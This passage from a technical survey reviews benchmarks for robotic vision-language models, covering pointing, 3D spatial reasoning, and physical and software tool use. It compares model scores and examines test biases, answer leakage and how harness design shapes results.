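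Point-Bench is the largest, with 982 questions in five categories: positions ("Point to the leftmost tree in the image"), usable parts ("Point to the handle used for pouring"), counting, directions relative to a marked point, and open-ended reasoning. Annotators tried each draft question on three models and kept it only if at most one got it right. This made the test hard at first, but it also put those three models at a disadvantage. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 29.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.8%. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 75.4%. The researchers warn that their masks are coarse around irregular shapes, and that models may have trained on the public questions by now.

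### ACE-Brain-0.6 and the closed models

*ACE-Brain-0.6*, from October 2026, has the most recent broad comparison. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM with 9 billion parameters, on about 1.5 million samples of pointing, counting and related tasks. They ran the fine-tuned model and 13 others through the same software on seven public tests. Four of these are described above, and the other three are PixMo-Count, which tests counting, and RoboAfford and ShareRobot, which mainly test affordances. The developers also evaluated the models on their own test, RobotGrounding.

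| Model | Where2Place | RoboSpatial | RefSpatial-Bench | Point-Bench | Average of all seven | RobotGrounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Brain-0.6 (9B) | 81.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 93.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.1 | 69.6 | 80.1 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 91.1 |
| PhysBrain 1.5 (8B) | 76.3 | 69.7 | 55.6 | 69.9 | 67.4 | 87.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (before fine-tuning) | 72.0 | 53.5 | 57.8 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 86.7 |
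| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.2 | 80.9 | 51.6 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 54.2 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 92.0 |

A small open model can therefore match the strongest closed ones on these tests, at least after training aimed at them. Its 1.7-point lead over Astra is fragile, though, because most of it comes from Where2Place, which has only 100 items. Without that test, the lead is 0.3 points.

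Astra remains well ahead on RefSpatial-Bench, particularly on questions about where to put an object, scoring 84 to ACE-Brain's 75. ACE-Brain's developers think their training data is the reason. The data marks free space in the flat image without checking that there is a surface to support the object or enough room around it. Adding several thousand more placement questions of the same kind made no difference. ACE-Brain's overall score is lower than its score on either the locating or the placement questions, probably because the average also includes the 77 unseen combinations. That would mean the model does worst on those.

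The rankings may also depend on the limit on answer length, which was 128 tokens except on PixMo-Count. This limit suits ACE-Brain, which its developers trained to answer without reasoning first, but it may hold back a model that does better when it reasons at length. The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. On the public part of Ref-Adv, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65.6% and the ordinary version scored 53.4%. On Point-Bench, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step lowered its score from 46.8% to 30.9%.

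RobotGrounding needs more caution, because its developers trained the winning model on the same kinds of question. Most of that model's improvement over the original Qwen model came from getting better at noticing that an object is absent, noticing that no object has a certain property, and finding the same object in a second camera view. The test also doesn't separate the best models well. Four are within 2.5 points of each other, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which is 11 points behind Astra on the public average.

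The types of error on RobotGrounding are more informative than the totals. Astra often reports objects that aren't there, which on a robot would send the arm towards the wrong thing. ACE-Brain more often misses objects that are there, which would leave the arm idle.

### Whether pointing carries over to acting

PointArena tested whether Point-Bench scores track success on a real robot arm. Ten people gave the arm instructions, and it moved to wherever the model pointed and picked up or put down an object there. The arm's success rate followed the scores closely, with an R² of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). But the comparison has only three data points: GPT-4o, a small pointing model called Molmo-7B-D and a human. If the two measures were unrelated, three points would still fit a line at least that well about 18% of the time.

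In that set-up, the point is the command to the arm. A VLA has no such step, so one built on a VLM that points well can still pick up the wrong cup. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested for this kind of failure on six tabletop tasks with the SO-101, a low-cost arm. A policy had to choose a cup by its state (open, closed, upright or upside down), choose the smallest or largest object, choose an object by its distance from another, put one object on a given side of another, choose the third object from the left, or leave a given number of objects in a bowl. The data set has 1,200 human demonstrations for training and 2,892 rollouts by the trained policies, 4,092 episodes in all.

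In this test, "unseen" means that the object, the concept and the movement are all familiar and only their combination is new. During training, the policies saw an instruction about an upside-down striped cup, and they saw the arm pick up an upside-down white cup after the instruction "Move a white cup into the bowl". No training instruction mentioned an upside-down white cup. In the test, an upright and an upside-down white cup stand side by side, and the policy has to take the upside-down one.

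The researchers also repeated 120 of the unseen scenes with instructions that named the object or action directly. For example, the robot was told to move the crushed Coke can, which had previously been described as the can "closest to the airplane toy with propellers". Three policies completed all the trials.

| Policy | Seen arrangements (120 rollouts) | Unseen arrangements (300) | 120 matched unseen scenes, spatial instruction | Same scenes, plain instruction |
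|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 60.8% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 45.0% | 83.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 (language model frozen) | 67.5% | 44.3% | 41.7% | 81.7% |

The policies could usually make the movement but often chose the wrong target. In 75 of 77 failures on the cup-state task, they took another cup of the same type. In the task about positions in a row, 74 of 79 failures involved the wrong object.

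The gap may partly reflect novelty, because the plain instructions had appeared in training and the spatial combinations had not. On seen arrangements, the policies scored about 15 points lower with spatial instructions than with plain ones. The scenes are different, but this suggests that perhaps half of the gap comes from spatial language itself and the rest from the new combinations. Plain instructions can also be easier to satisfy. In the placement task, "next to the red block" allows any side, whereas "to the left of" allows only one.

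The drop from seen to unseen arrangements also depends heavily on the counting task. Without it, the drop is 14 to 22 points instead of 21 to 28. Each of the three policies failed all 50 unseen counting rollouts, and in 148 of these 150 failures the arm never moved. Both withheld counting combinations start with two objects in the bowl, so the problem may be specific to that starting scene. In the placement task, π0.5 and GR00T did better on unseen arrangements than on seen ones, while MolmoAct2 fell from 80% to 50%.

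The tests also included scenes in which the robot should do nothing. When the bowl already held the right number of objects, the policies stayed still in 80% to 85% of rollouts. But they also often froze when they should have moved, so this is little evidence that they were counting. When the instruction named a cup state or a position that didn't exist in the scene, all three policies acted anyway, every time. Most pointing tests can't detect this absent-target mistake.

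Tien-Smith and colleagues did not run pointing tests on the VLMs inside these policies, so their results don't show whether a better pointing score would have helped. One of their comparisons does bear on how much of a VLM's ability survives robot training. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 67.5% of rollouts on seen arrangements when the language model was frozen, but in only 20.8% when training changed the whole network. The two versions also differed in learning rate and in how the researchers trimmed the training recordings, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

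## Tests of 3D spatial reasoning

To act on a spot that a model has correctly marked in a 2D image, a robot also needs to know how far away the spot is, what is in front of it and what lies outside the image. Developers call this spatial reasoning.

3D spatial reasoning covers several skills that a model can have separately. Suppose someone sitting across a kitchen counter asks a robot for "the jar on my left". The robot has to see that the jar is behind the kettle, which is a relation within one image, and judge that it is about 60 centimetres away, which is a measurement. If a head camera and a wrist camera each show part of the counter, the robot has to combine the two views. It also has to take the person's viewpoint, because their left is its right. If the jar were in the pantry instead, the robot would have to remember the layout from an earlier trip through the house.

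Nine tests cover these skills between them:

| Test | Questions | Main skill | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 2,638 | Relations in one image, counting | Photographs from existing vision datasets |
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 3,640 | Relations in one image, from a robot's position | Scanned and simulated rooms |
| 3DSRBench | 2,772 | Height, position and facing direction | Everyday photographs, some rendered rooms |
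| OmniSpatial | 1,533 | Mixed | Everyday photographs, psychology tests, driving exams, robot datasets |
| MindCube | 21,154 | Combining views | Photographs and scans of rooms and objects |
| MMSI-Bench | 1,000 | Combining views | Indoor, driving and robot datasets |
| ViewSpatial-Bench | 5,712 | Taking another viewpoint | Scanned rooms, everyday photographs |
| SAT | 150 | Effects of movement | Real photographs |
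| VSI-Bench | 5,130 | Measuring and remembering a space | 288 videos of real rooms |

### Relations in one image

A typical depth item in CV-Bench names two objects in a photograph, and the model picks the one closer to the camera. Other items involve counting or relative position. EmbSpatial-Bench has similar questions about views a robot might have of a room, with answers such as left, above, close or far. The two tests rank models in almost the same order.

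3DSRBench has more items in which the 2D image is misleading. For example, a stool at the back of a room often appears higher in a photograph than a table at the front, although it is actually lower. The scoring is also stricter. According to the appendix to *PhysBrain 1.5*, the official version repeats each question with the image flipped and the answer options reordered, and the model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. With two options and four versions, random guessing would earn credit on about one question in 16 instead of one in two. A score in the sixties is therefore much better here than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

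*OmniSpatial* (2025) is the broadest of the nine, with 50 types of question in four categories: predicting motion, abstract spatial logic, interaction with a scene and perspective-taking. It also includes 6,902 training questions, which *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) used to train a model before testing it on the other 1,533. The overall average mixes puzzles from psychology tests with scenes in which a robot might work, so the category scores are more useful to a robot developer than the total.

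### Several views and other viewpoints

*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, a set of questions about objects that aren't visible in the current view. In the "rotation" setting, the camera turns on the spot. In "around", it moves around a group of objects. In "among", each photograph shows one central object from a different side, with a different neighbour behind it. For example, if a photograph from the south shows a sofa behind a plant, someone standing to the west and facing the plant has the sofa on their left, even if the photograph from the west doesn't show it.

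OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 93.3% on rotation but only 34.2% on "among", where random guessing gets 32.3%. The total score therefore depends heavily on the mix of settings. "Among" makes up 86% of the full test but only 57% of the 1,050-question version that most developers run, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

Wang and colleagues also tested why models did poorly, using a small open model that scored 37.8% on the shorter version. Adding photographs from in-between positions made almost no difference (37.9%). Replacing the photographs with a correct overhead map of the objects and cameras lowered the score to 32.0%, so the model had trouble using a correct layout as well as seeing the scene. Training on 10,000 worked examples that drew a map and then reasoned from it raised the score to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 61.3%. Scores on this test can therefore rise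 quickly with training on the same type of question.

*MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is harder to train for than tests generated from templates, because human experts chose its sets of images and wrote its questions.

ViewSpatial-Bench tests the camera's viewpoint and that of a person in the scene separately. If a man faces the camera with a cup at the right edge of the picture, the cup is on his left. *S-Mind* (2026) counts 2,769 questions from the camera's perspective and 2,943 from the person's. SAT tests the effects of movement, such as whether turning right and stepping forward would bring the viewer closer to a chair. SAT has only 150 questions, so each is worth two thirds of a percentage point.

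### VSI-Bench and mean relative accuracy

VSI-Bench, introduced in *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a model can watch a video of a walk through a room and answer questions about the whole space. The videos come from three public collections of scanned interiors, including homes, offices and factories. Four of the eight tasks require a number: the count of a type of object, the length of an object, the distance between two objects, or the size of the room. The other four are multiple choice. The model picks the nearest of four objects, puts objects in order of appearance, fills in the turns on a route, or works out a direction. For example, it might have to choose whether a microwave is to the front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right of a viewer who stands by the sofa facing a suitcase.

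An exact match would be too strict for the numerical tasks, so the researchers devised mean relative accuracy (MRA):

MRA = (1/10) × the number of thresholds θ in {0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95} for which |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ

Here y is the true value and ŷ is the model's answer. Suppose two objects are 2.0 m apart and the model answers 1.72 m. The relative error is 0.28 / 2.0 = 0.14. At θ = 0.50, the error must be below 0.50, so the answer passes. It also passes each threshold up to 0.85, where the limit is 0.15. It fails at 0.90 and 0.95, where the limits are 0.10 and 0.05. It passes eight of the ten thresholds, so the score is 0.8.

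VSI-Bench scores relative error, so the same absolute error lowers the score more at short range. An answer that is 28 cm off scores 1.0 if the true distance is 6 m and 0 if it is half a metre. An answer of 3 m or more for the 2 m gap also scores 0. Q-Spatial-Bench, the 101-question distance test, is far more lenient and accepts any answer within a factor of two, so 3.9 m would pass. Neither rule is a good test of the precision needed for gripping, since an error of 28 cm can score full marks on VSI-Bench but is far too large for an arm reaching for a cup. VSI-Bench also excludes very small objects to keep recognition easy.

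People averaged 79% on a 400-question sample. They scored 94% to 100% on counting, directions, routes and order, and did much worse at estimating sizes and distances. A realistic ceiling for the full test is therefore well below 100%.

### Answering without the images

A simple check on any question-answering test is to run it without the images. If a model still beats guessing, it is relying on something other than sight. *Lost on Campus* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning for robots, compares a text-only run of Qwen3.5-27B with random guessing and with always giving the most common answer. The text-only model did about as well as these baselines, and adding the images improved its score substantially.

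VSI-Bench seemed to pass the same check in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 34.0 with the video and 14.5 without it. But always giving the most frequent answer also scores 34.0, which was already a warning sign. Across six strong models, answers given without the video were generally worse than this baseline, except on object size, where models can rely on typical dimensions, such as the length of a sofa.

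*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three of its five authors with VSI-Bench, argues that the usual blind run is too weak a check. It shows what a model can already answer without looking, but not what the model could learn from patterns in the questions. To measure this, the researchers split a test's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four of them with the answers included, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test.

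This training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, although gains on CV-Bench ranged from 13 to 18 points across repeat runs. The control was MMStar, a general image test whose creators had removed questions that language models could answer without the images. Before training, the model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so an ordinary blind run would have shown little difference between the two tests. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

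Simple counts reveal patterns in the answers to VSI-Bench and CV-Bench. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, while bookcases are the closer object in none of 42. In VSI-Bench's size questions, the average size of the object's category predicts most of the answer, because dishwashers, for instance, are nearly all the same size.

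Answers can also leak between questions about the same room. VSI-Bench has about 18 questions per video, so one question can contain part of the answer to another. Brown and colleagues tested this by keeping all the questions about a room in the same part of the data. The language model's gain only fell from 17.9 points to 17.0, but a simpler statistical model fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly on questions about order of appearance. Most of the shortcut therefore comes from general patterns in the questions and answers. The experiment covered only scans of real rooms. The risk may be greater in simulated rooms, like some of those in EmbSpatial-Bench, because simulators tend to reuse a limited stock of rooms and furniture.

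Developers train their models on questions made with the same templates as the test, even if they don't train on the test answers. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on VSI-Train-10K, a set of 10,000 VSI-style questions about rooms outside the test. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without seeing the room. *PhysBrain 1.5* lists a set with the same name among its training data, along with the much larger VSI-590K.

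The researchers then released VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote filters for each question type and removed the 2,768 of 5,130 questions whose answers were easiest to predict. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap, which is the part of the score that depends on seeing the video, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

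This version is an improvement but still has problems. The blind score of 32.0 is well above the model's 20.3 before training. The filters also changed what the test covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones. The gap widened substantially for only two of the seven models. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat their five-part procedure on the remaining questions, and they advise against using the set as a direct replacement for the original.

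Whether relying on typical sizes counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of judgment. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) attributes GPT-5's strong numerical scores on VSI-Bench to knowledge of typical sizes, which people use too. Knowing that mugs are about ten centimetres tall is useful to a robot, but it can mislead the robot about an espresso cup. If a test contains only objects of ordinary size, its results can't show whether a model measured each object or recalled the average.

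Answer options leak information as well. *SpatiaLab* (2026), which has 1,400 questions about everyday scenes, found that scores dropped by about 10% to 25% when models had to answer in their own words. The best model in that format, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%, while people scored 64.9%. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared the two formats on the same block-counting questions and also tested models without the images. It found that options can greatly improve a score even when the model hasn't counted any blocks.

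### Objects that never appear in the video

Models that ignore the video can also benefit from errors in a test's answer key. *ReVSI* (2026) checked VSI-Bench's counting and size questions by hand and found that many answers came from faulty 3D scans that missed clearly visible objects or distorted their dimensions. STI-Bench, another video test, has a similar problem. *ReSTI* (2026) audited it, excluding 282 questions and keeping 1,782.

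VSI-Bench also bases its answers on the whole video, but many models receive only 16 to 64 frames. If a room has four chairs and the sampled frames show two, a model that answers "two" gets no credit. The original paper found that the number of frames made little difference to scores, but *ReVSI* shows that with fewer than 32 frames, many questions become unanswerable or have a different correct answer. It recommends at least 64 frames.

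A rebuilt version of VSI-Bench has 381 scenes, new measurements and separate answers for each number of frames. It also balances the counts. Always answering "2" scores 62% on the original counting task, because MRA gives full credit when the true count is two and 0.4 when it is three. The best constant answer scores 52% on the new version.

The table compares scores on the two versions. The paper's VSI-Bench averages seem to include the order-of-appearance task for only some models, so the averages here cover the seven tasks that both versions share.

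| Model | Counting, VSI-Bench | Counting, ReVSI | Average, VSI-Bench | Average, ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 | 57.2 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 | 46.9 | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.9 | 43.8 | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 73.2 | 48.4 | 65.7 | 49.1 |

All three open models beat Gemini 3 Pro on VSI-Bench, but none does on ReVSI. Cambrian-S, which was trained specifically for spatial questions, drops from first on VSI-Bench to last on ReVSI. Both closed models scored lower on VSI-Bench's counting questions than a baseline that always answers "2".

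To find out why, the researchers removed every frame that showed the object in question, so the correct count was always zero. People got every question right, while GPT-5.2 got 74.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%, Qwen3-VL-32B 50.5%, InternVL3.5-38B 9.1% and Cambrian-S 1.1%. When the video was entirely black, InternVL3.5 still tended to answer "2". InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B had similar scores on object size with real videos (70.2 and 68.6), but with black videos InternVL3.5 still scored 48.6 and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.3.

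A black screen is an easy case, however. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered zero every time when the video was black, but when the video showed the rest of the room, it reported objects that weren't there about half the time. This mistake matters more for a robot than an error on black video, since its camera will nearly always show something.

### Scores in late 2026

*PhysBrain 1.5* reports comparable scores from September 2026 for eight of the nine tests. The closed models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning.

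| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 96.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 81.3 (Hy-EmbVLM-1.0) |
| CV-Bench | 84.9 | 90.0 | 87.8 | 90.0 (PhysBrain 1.5) |
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 79.8 | 84.7 | 81.1 | 82.1 (Cosmos 3 Nano) |
| MindCube (1,050 questions) | 78.8 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 94.2 (ACE-Brain-0.5) |
| 3DSRBench | 62.3 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 63.0 (PhysBrain 1.5) |
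| VSI-Bench | 59.8 | 51.8 | 21.3 | 65.9 (RynnBrain 1.1) |
| MMSI-Bench | 57.9 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 46.0 (RynnBrain 1.1) |
| ViewSpatial-Bench | 54.2 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 62.5 (PhysBrain 1.5) |

Scores on SAT are close to the ceiling, with Astra missing only five of the 150 questions. CV-Bench no longer separates strong models. Scores on EmbSpatial-Bench seem to have levelled off below 85. All twelve models in the comparison score between 75.2 and 84.7 on it, and the best of the 51 models that Navasardyan and Davtyan compared scored 84.1.

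Models trained for MindCube nearly solve it, but the skill doesn't seem to transfer well to other tests. The training that more than doubled PhysBrain's MindCube score raised its MMSI-Bench score only from 30.8 to 41.0, although MMSI-Bench also requires combining views. ACE-Brain-0.5, the MindCube leader, scores 35.8 on MMSI-Bench. Astra's 78.8 on MindCube may therefore be a better sign of general ability than the higher scores of open models, although OpenAI doesn't publish enough detail about its training data to rule out similar training.

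Models can still improve a lot on MMSI-Bench, ViewSpatial-Bench and 3DSRBench. The same seems true of OmniSpatial, where Navasardyan and Davtyan's best model scored 59.6.

Models can also still improve on VSI-Bench, but its scores are the hardest to interpret. Opus 5 scored 21.3, less than a model would get by always giving the same answer. Given its other scores, this suggests a problem with the answer format or the video input more than a lack of ability. Two reports give RynnBrain 1.1 scores nine points apart, and a third, *ABot-ER*, gives it 71.6. The remaining errors do seem to be about space for at least one strong model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Video-Index* (2026) attributes 58% of its errors on VSI-Bench to spatial relations and metric scale.

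## Tests of tool use: handling physical tools and calling software tools

Robot developers use "tool use" for two separate abilities. A robot uses a physical tool when it sweeps rice off a table with a brush or tightens a screw with a screwdriver. A model uses a software tool when it calls a function, such as an object detector, a zoom function, a motion planner or a ready-made grasping skill, and reads the result. Cleaning up the rice could take both, since the model might call a detector to find the grains before the arm picks up the brush. But a good score on one ability is no evidence about the other, because a model can call functions without error and still grip the brush by the wrong end.

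### Physical tools

To use a tool, a robot has to choose one that suits the job, hold it in the right place and move the working end correctly. Question-answering tests can cover the choice and the grip, as Point-It-Out does with its wet-hand question and Point-Bench with its pouring-handle question. The answer is only a location in the image, so a model that picks the towel because it is the only cloth in the photograph gets the same credit as one that knows towels absorb water. To test whether a model knows why a tool suits the job, an item needs a wrong tool that looks right. For example, it could show a cross-head screw and two screwdrivers, only one with a cross-shaped tip.

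Evaluation suites include few tests of physical tool use. None of the three ability lists from 2026 described earlier has a group for tools, so any questions about them fall under the affordance tests. Closed-loop benchmarks also have few tool tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for weak coverage of tool use, among other things, and lists it as one of the 24 manipulation skills in its own tasks. Judging by the names of its 42 simulated tasks, though, only sweeping blocks and playing a xylophone seem to need a tool, with fastening screws as a possible third. The overall score averages five groups of tasks equally, and these tasks are in groups of 12 and eight, so sweeping and the xylophone together make up about 4% of it, or nearly 7% with the screws.

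Scores on these tasks are also too low to separate strong systems. On the benchmark's 100-point partial-credit scale, GPT-6 Astra and the four strongest policies on the September 2026 leaderboard all scored at most 4 on sweeping and at most 8 on the xylophone.

In other tasks, the robot only moves tools. RoboDojo has one in which the robot stores tools in a toolbox. *VABAR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a robot sort industrial tools into bins and hang wrenches, screwdrivers and hammers on a pegboard. These tasks test whether the robot can grasp and place an awkward shape, but not whether it can use a tool. A developer whose robot must sweep or tighten screws will probably have to write extra closed-loop tasks and score the result, such as how many blocks it sweeps into the dustpan.

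### What a harness gives the model

A model calls software tools through a harness, the fixed program that controls what the model sees, which functions it may call and what results it receives. Designing a harness involves many decisions, as the one Zhang and colleagues built for RoboDojo shows.

Suppose the instruction is to pick up a pair of scissors. Before its first move, the model gets a description of the robot, including the height of the table and the reach of the arms, and general advice, such as using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. It also gets a "task recipe" taken from the benchmark's documentation, which describes the task and how partial credit works. It never gets depth measurements or object positions, so it has to estimate the scissors' position in metres from the camera images.

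To move the robot, the model gives new values for any of 14 numbers, seven for each arm, and attaches a note about what it sees and why it is moving. If it asks for a height outside the allowed range, the error message gives the limits. The model's context keeps all the text but only the two latest sets of images, so the model depends on its notes for anything it saw earlier. Longer movements use more of the simulator's steps, so an attempt can end before the model has used all its calls.

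Zhang and colleagues left out functions such as "pick" and "place" because these would solve part of the task outside the model. With a "pick" function, the scissors task would test little more than recognizing scissors. The recipe, however, makes the task easier because it includes the requirement that the object rise at least 10 centimetres. In one logged attempt, the model wrote that it would lift the scissors by more than that. The trained policies on the leaderboard never received this text, but they could train on the 100 demonstrations that Chen and colleagues supply for each of 34 tasks, while the agents trained on none.

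RoboDojo has since tightened its rules, publishing conditions for LLM agents on 14 November 2026. According to Yang and colleagues, the leaderboard now marks entries that deviate from these conditions with an asterisk and does not rank them. Deviations include prompts that contain a solution guide for a task or the scoring software's tolerances. The 10-centimetre rule seems close to such a deviation, although Yang and colleagues treat the September runs, which the RoboDojo team carried out itself, as a controlled comparison of language models.

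Giving the model more information can also lower its score. Zhang and colleagues repeated 340 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, adding a demonstration of the same task in a different layout. The success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a description in words. The drop with images has borderline statistical significance, since 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. With text, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

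The researchers also disturbed what the harness supplied in eight scenes where Astra had already picked up the right object. It still succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, and in six with the images mirrored or the main camera removed. It succeeded in three with only one wrist camera, and in three when the software shifted every movement by about 10 centimetres in a random direction. Astra normally solves 84% of attempts at this task, so it might have failed once or twice even in an undisturbed rerun of these scenes, but the drops to three are harder to explain that way.

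### LLM agents on RoboDojo

With the harness held fixed, the choice of model makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues rank 44 systems on a common scale built from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, ranks 39th, and GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, ranks sixth. DeepSeek-Flash ranks 33rd. Astra beat all 40 policies on the leaderboard of 10 September but is sixth here because the five systems above it came out in September or October 2026. Its exact rank is uncertain, since the 95% interval around its rating includes the ratings of the systems ranked third to tenth.

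The table shows success rates by task group for the three agents and for the two best policies on the September leaderboard.

| System | Generalization | Precision | Long-horizon | Memory | Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (agent) | 30.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| DM0.5 (policy) | 11.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 2.1 | 19.3 |
| G0.5 (policy) | 12.8 | 20.4 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 14.9 |
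| DeepSeek-Flash (agent) | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (agent) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Astra leads DM0.5 only because of the Open group, whose tasks set goals that Chen and colleagues deliberately left out of the training data. Without that group, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra's overall rank is therefore of little use to a developer who wants a robot for a fixed set of trained tasks. The Open column is the most relevant for a robot that will face requests nobody demonstrated in training.

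Individual tasks show the same split. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place, while no public policy succeeded in more than 0.7%. On a mahjong-based task, G0.5 succeeded in 90% of attempts and Astra in none, although Zhang and colleagues show one attempt in which Astra picked out the correct tile. In the tower-building task, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block, and it succeeded in 2% of attempts, against 78.7% for the best policy.

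Yang and colleagues compared this profile with the scores their scale predicts from a system's overall ability and each task's difficulty. The agents scored 12 points above prediction on Open tasks and 4 above on Memory tasks, but 7 below on Precision tasks and 9 below on Long-Horizon tasks. For the other policies, these gaps were under one point. The pattern comes from three agents on one benchmark, and Astra must account for most of the gap on Open tasks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash scored only 2.9 and 6.5 points there, so neither could have beaten its prediction by 12.

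Later models have much higher scores. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, lists it at 64.9% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 39.4%, GPT-6 Astra at 29.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 27.6%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement, also cites "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". Anthropic ran the tests itself, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. The product page does not describe the harness or specify whether the percentages are success rates or partial-credit scores.

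The Claude models' scores on Yang and colleagues' chart are probably partial-credit scores. The chart uses mean scores that Anthropic contributed to the RoboDojo leaderboard, and Astra's 29.8% is much closer to its earlier partial-credit score of 29.0 than to its success rate of 22.5%. If these are partial-credit scores, Fable 5.2 is well ahead of the best trained policy, which averages 42%, but it may not be ahead of the agent in *Auriga Technical Report*, whose 57.7% is a success rate. Astra's success rate was 6.5 points below its partial-credit score, and a similar gap would give Fable 5.2 a success rate of about 58%.

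Anthropic has not published results for each task, so Yang and colleagues could not fit Fable 5.2 to their scale or check whether it shares Astra's weaknesses. If Anthropic averaged the five groups in the usual way, then even with full marks on Open and Memory, Fable 5.2 would have averaged about 41 on generalization, precision and long tasks, where Astra averaged 22. It must therefore have scored higher than Astra on at least one of those three.

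### The same model through different interfaces

The choice of harness affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. Auriga's lead over the plainer RoboDojo interface is one example. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared interfaces more systematically, on several robot bodies. A model could command the robot step by step, write a Python program to control it, train a controller by reinforcement learning, or give instructions to an already trained controller.

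On kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, the models first controlled the arm directly, issuing seven-number movement commands and receiving camera images and force readings after each one. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of attempts, and several completed none. Success rates were far higher when the models supervised a VLA, accepting or overriding the actions it proposed.

The relevant comparison for a suite is with the VLA working alone, which still did better overall than the VLA supervised by a language model. Older language models interfered and lost most of the VLA's performance, while the best recent ones kept most of it and made some gains on tasks the VLA could not do alone. A high score for a language model that uses a VLA may therefore be mostly due to the VLA, so developers who report such a score should also report the score of the VLA working alone.

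The interface can also change which model looks best. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game where the model must keep a ball in the air with flippers. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent controller for the game, but did relatively poorly through the other interfaces. A suite that tested only step-by-step control would have missed this ability.

Some of these scores are also upper bounds on real-time performance, because the researchers paused the simulator while the model generated each command. Balancing a legged robot would take about 83 commands per second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds. The pause matters less for an arm fixed to a table, which doesn't need constant commands to stay balanced.

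### VABAR

Xie and colleagues built VABAR to test agents that write robot programs. It covers factory-style work in which the job stays the same while the objects and their positions vary. The six tasks are sorting tools, hanging tools, assembling gears, packing syringes into a disposal box, plugging in a USB-C cable and routing a cable around pegs. Each has an easier and a harder level. For example, the harder gear task has three gears instead of two, and the harder sorting task has cluttered tools instead of separate ones.

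The benchmark includes a library of 33 skills for finding objects, grasping, planning movements and checking results. The researchers compared three ways of producing a program. In the first, a person connected the skills by hand. In the second, Claude Opus 5 connected them through a robotics harness called Graph-as-Policy (GaP). In the third, the same model worked inside Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the harness or the library. GaP tests and revises its program in simulation and then runs the finished program repeatedly, whereas the RoboDojo agents choose every movement during the attempt.

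The table gives success rates in percent, with the easier level before the slash and the harder one after it. Each condition had 30 instances.

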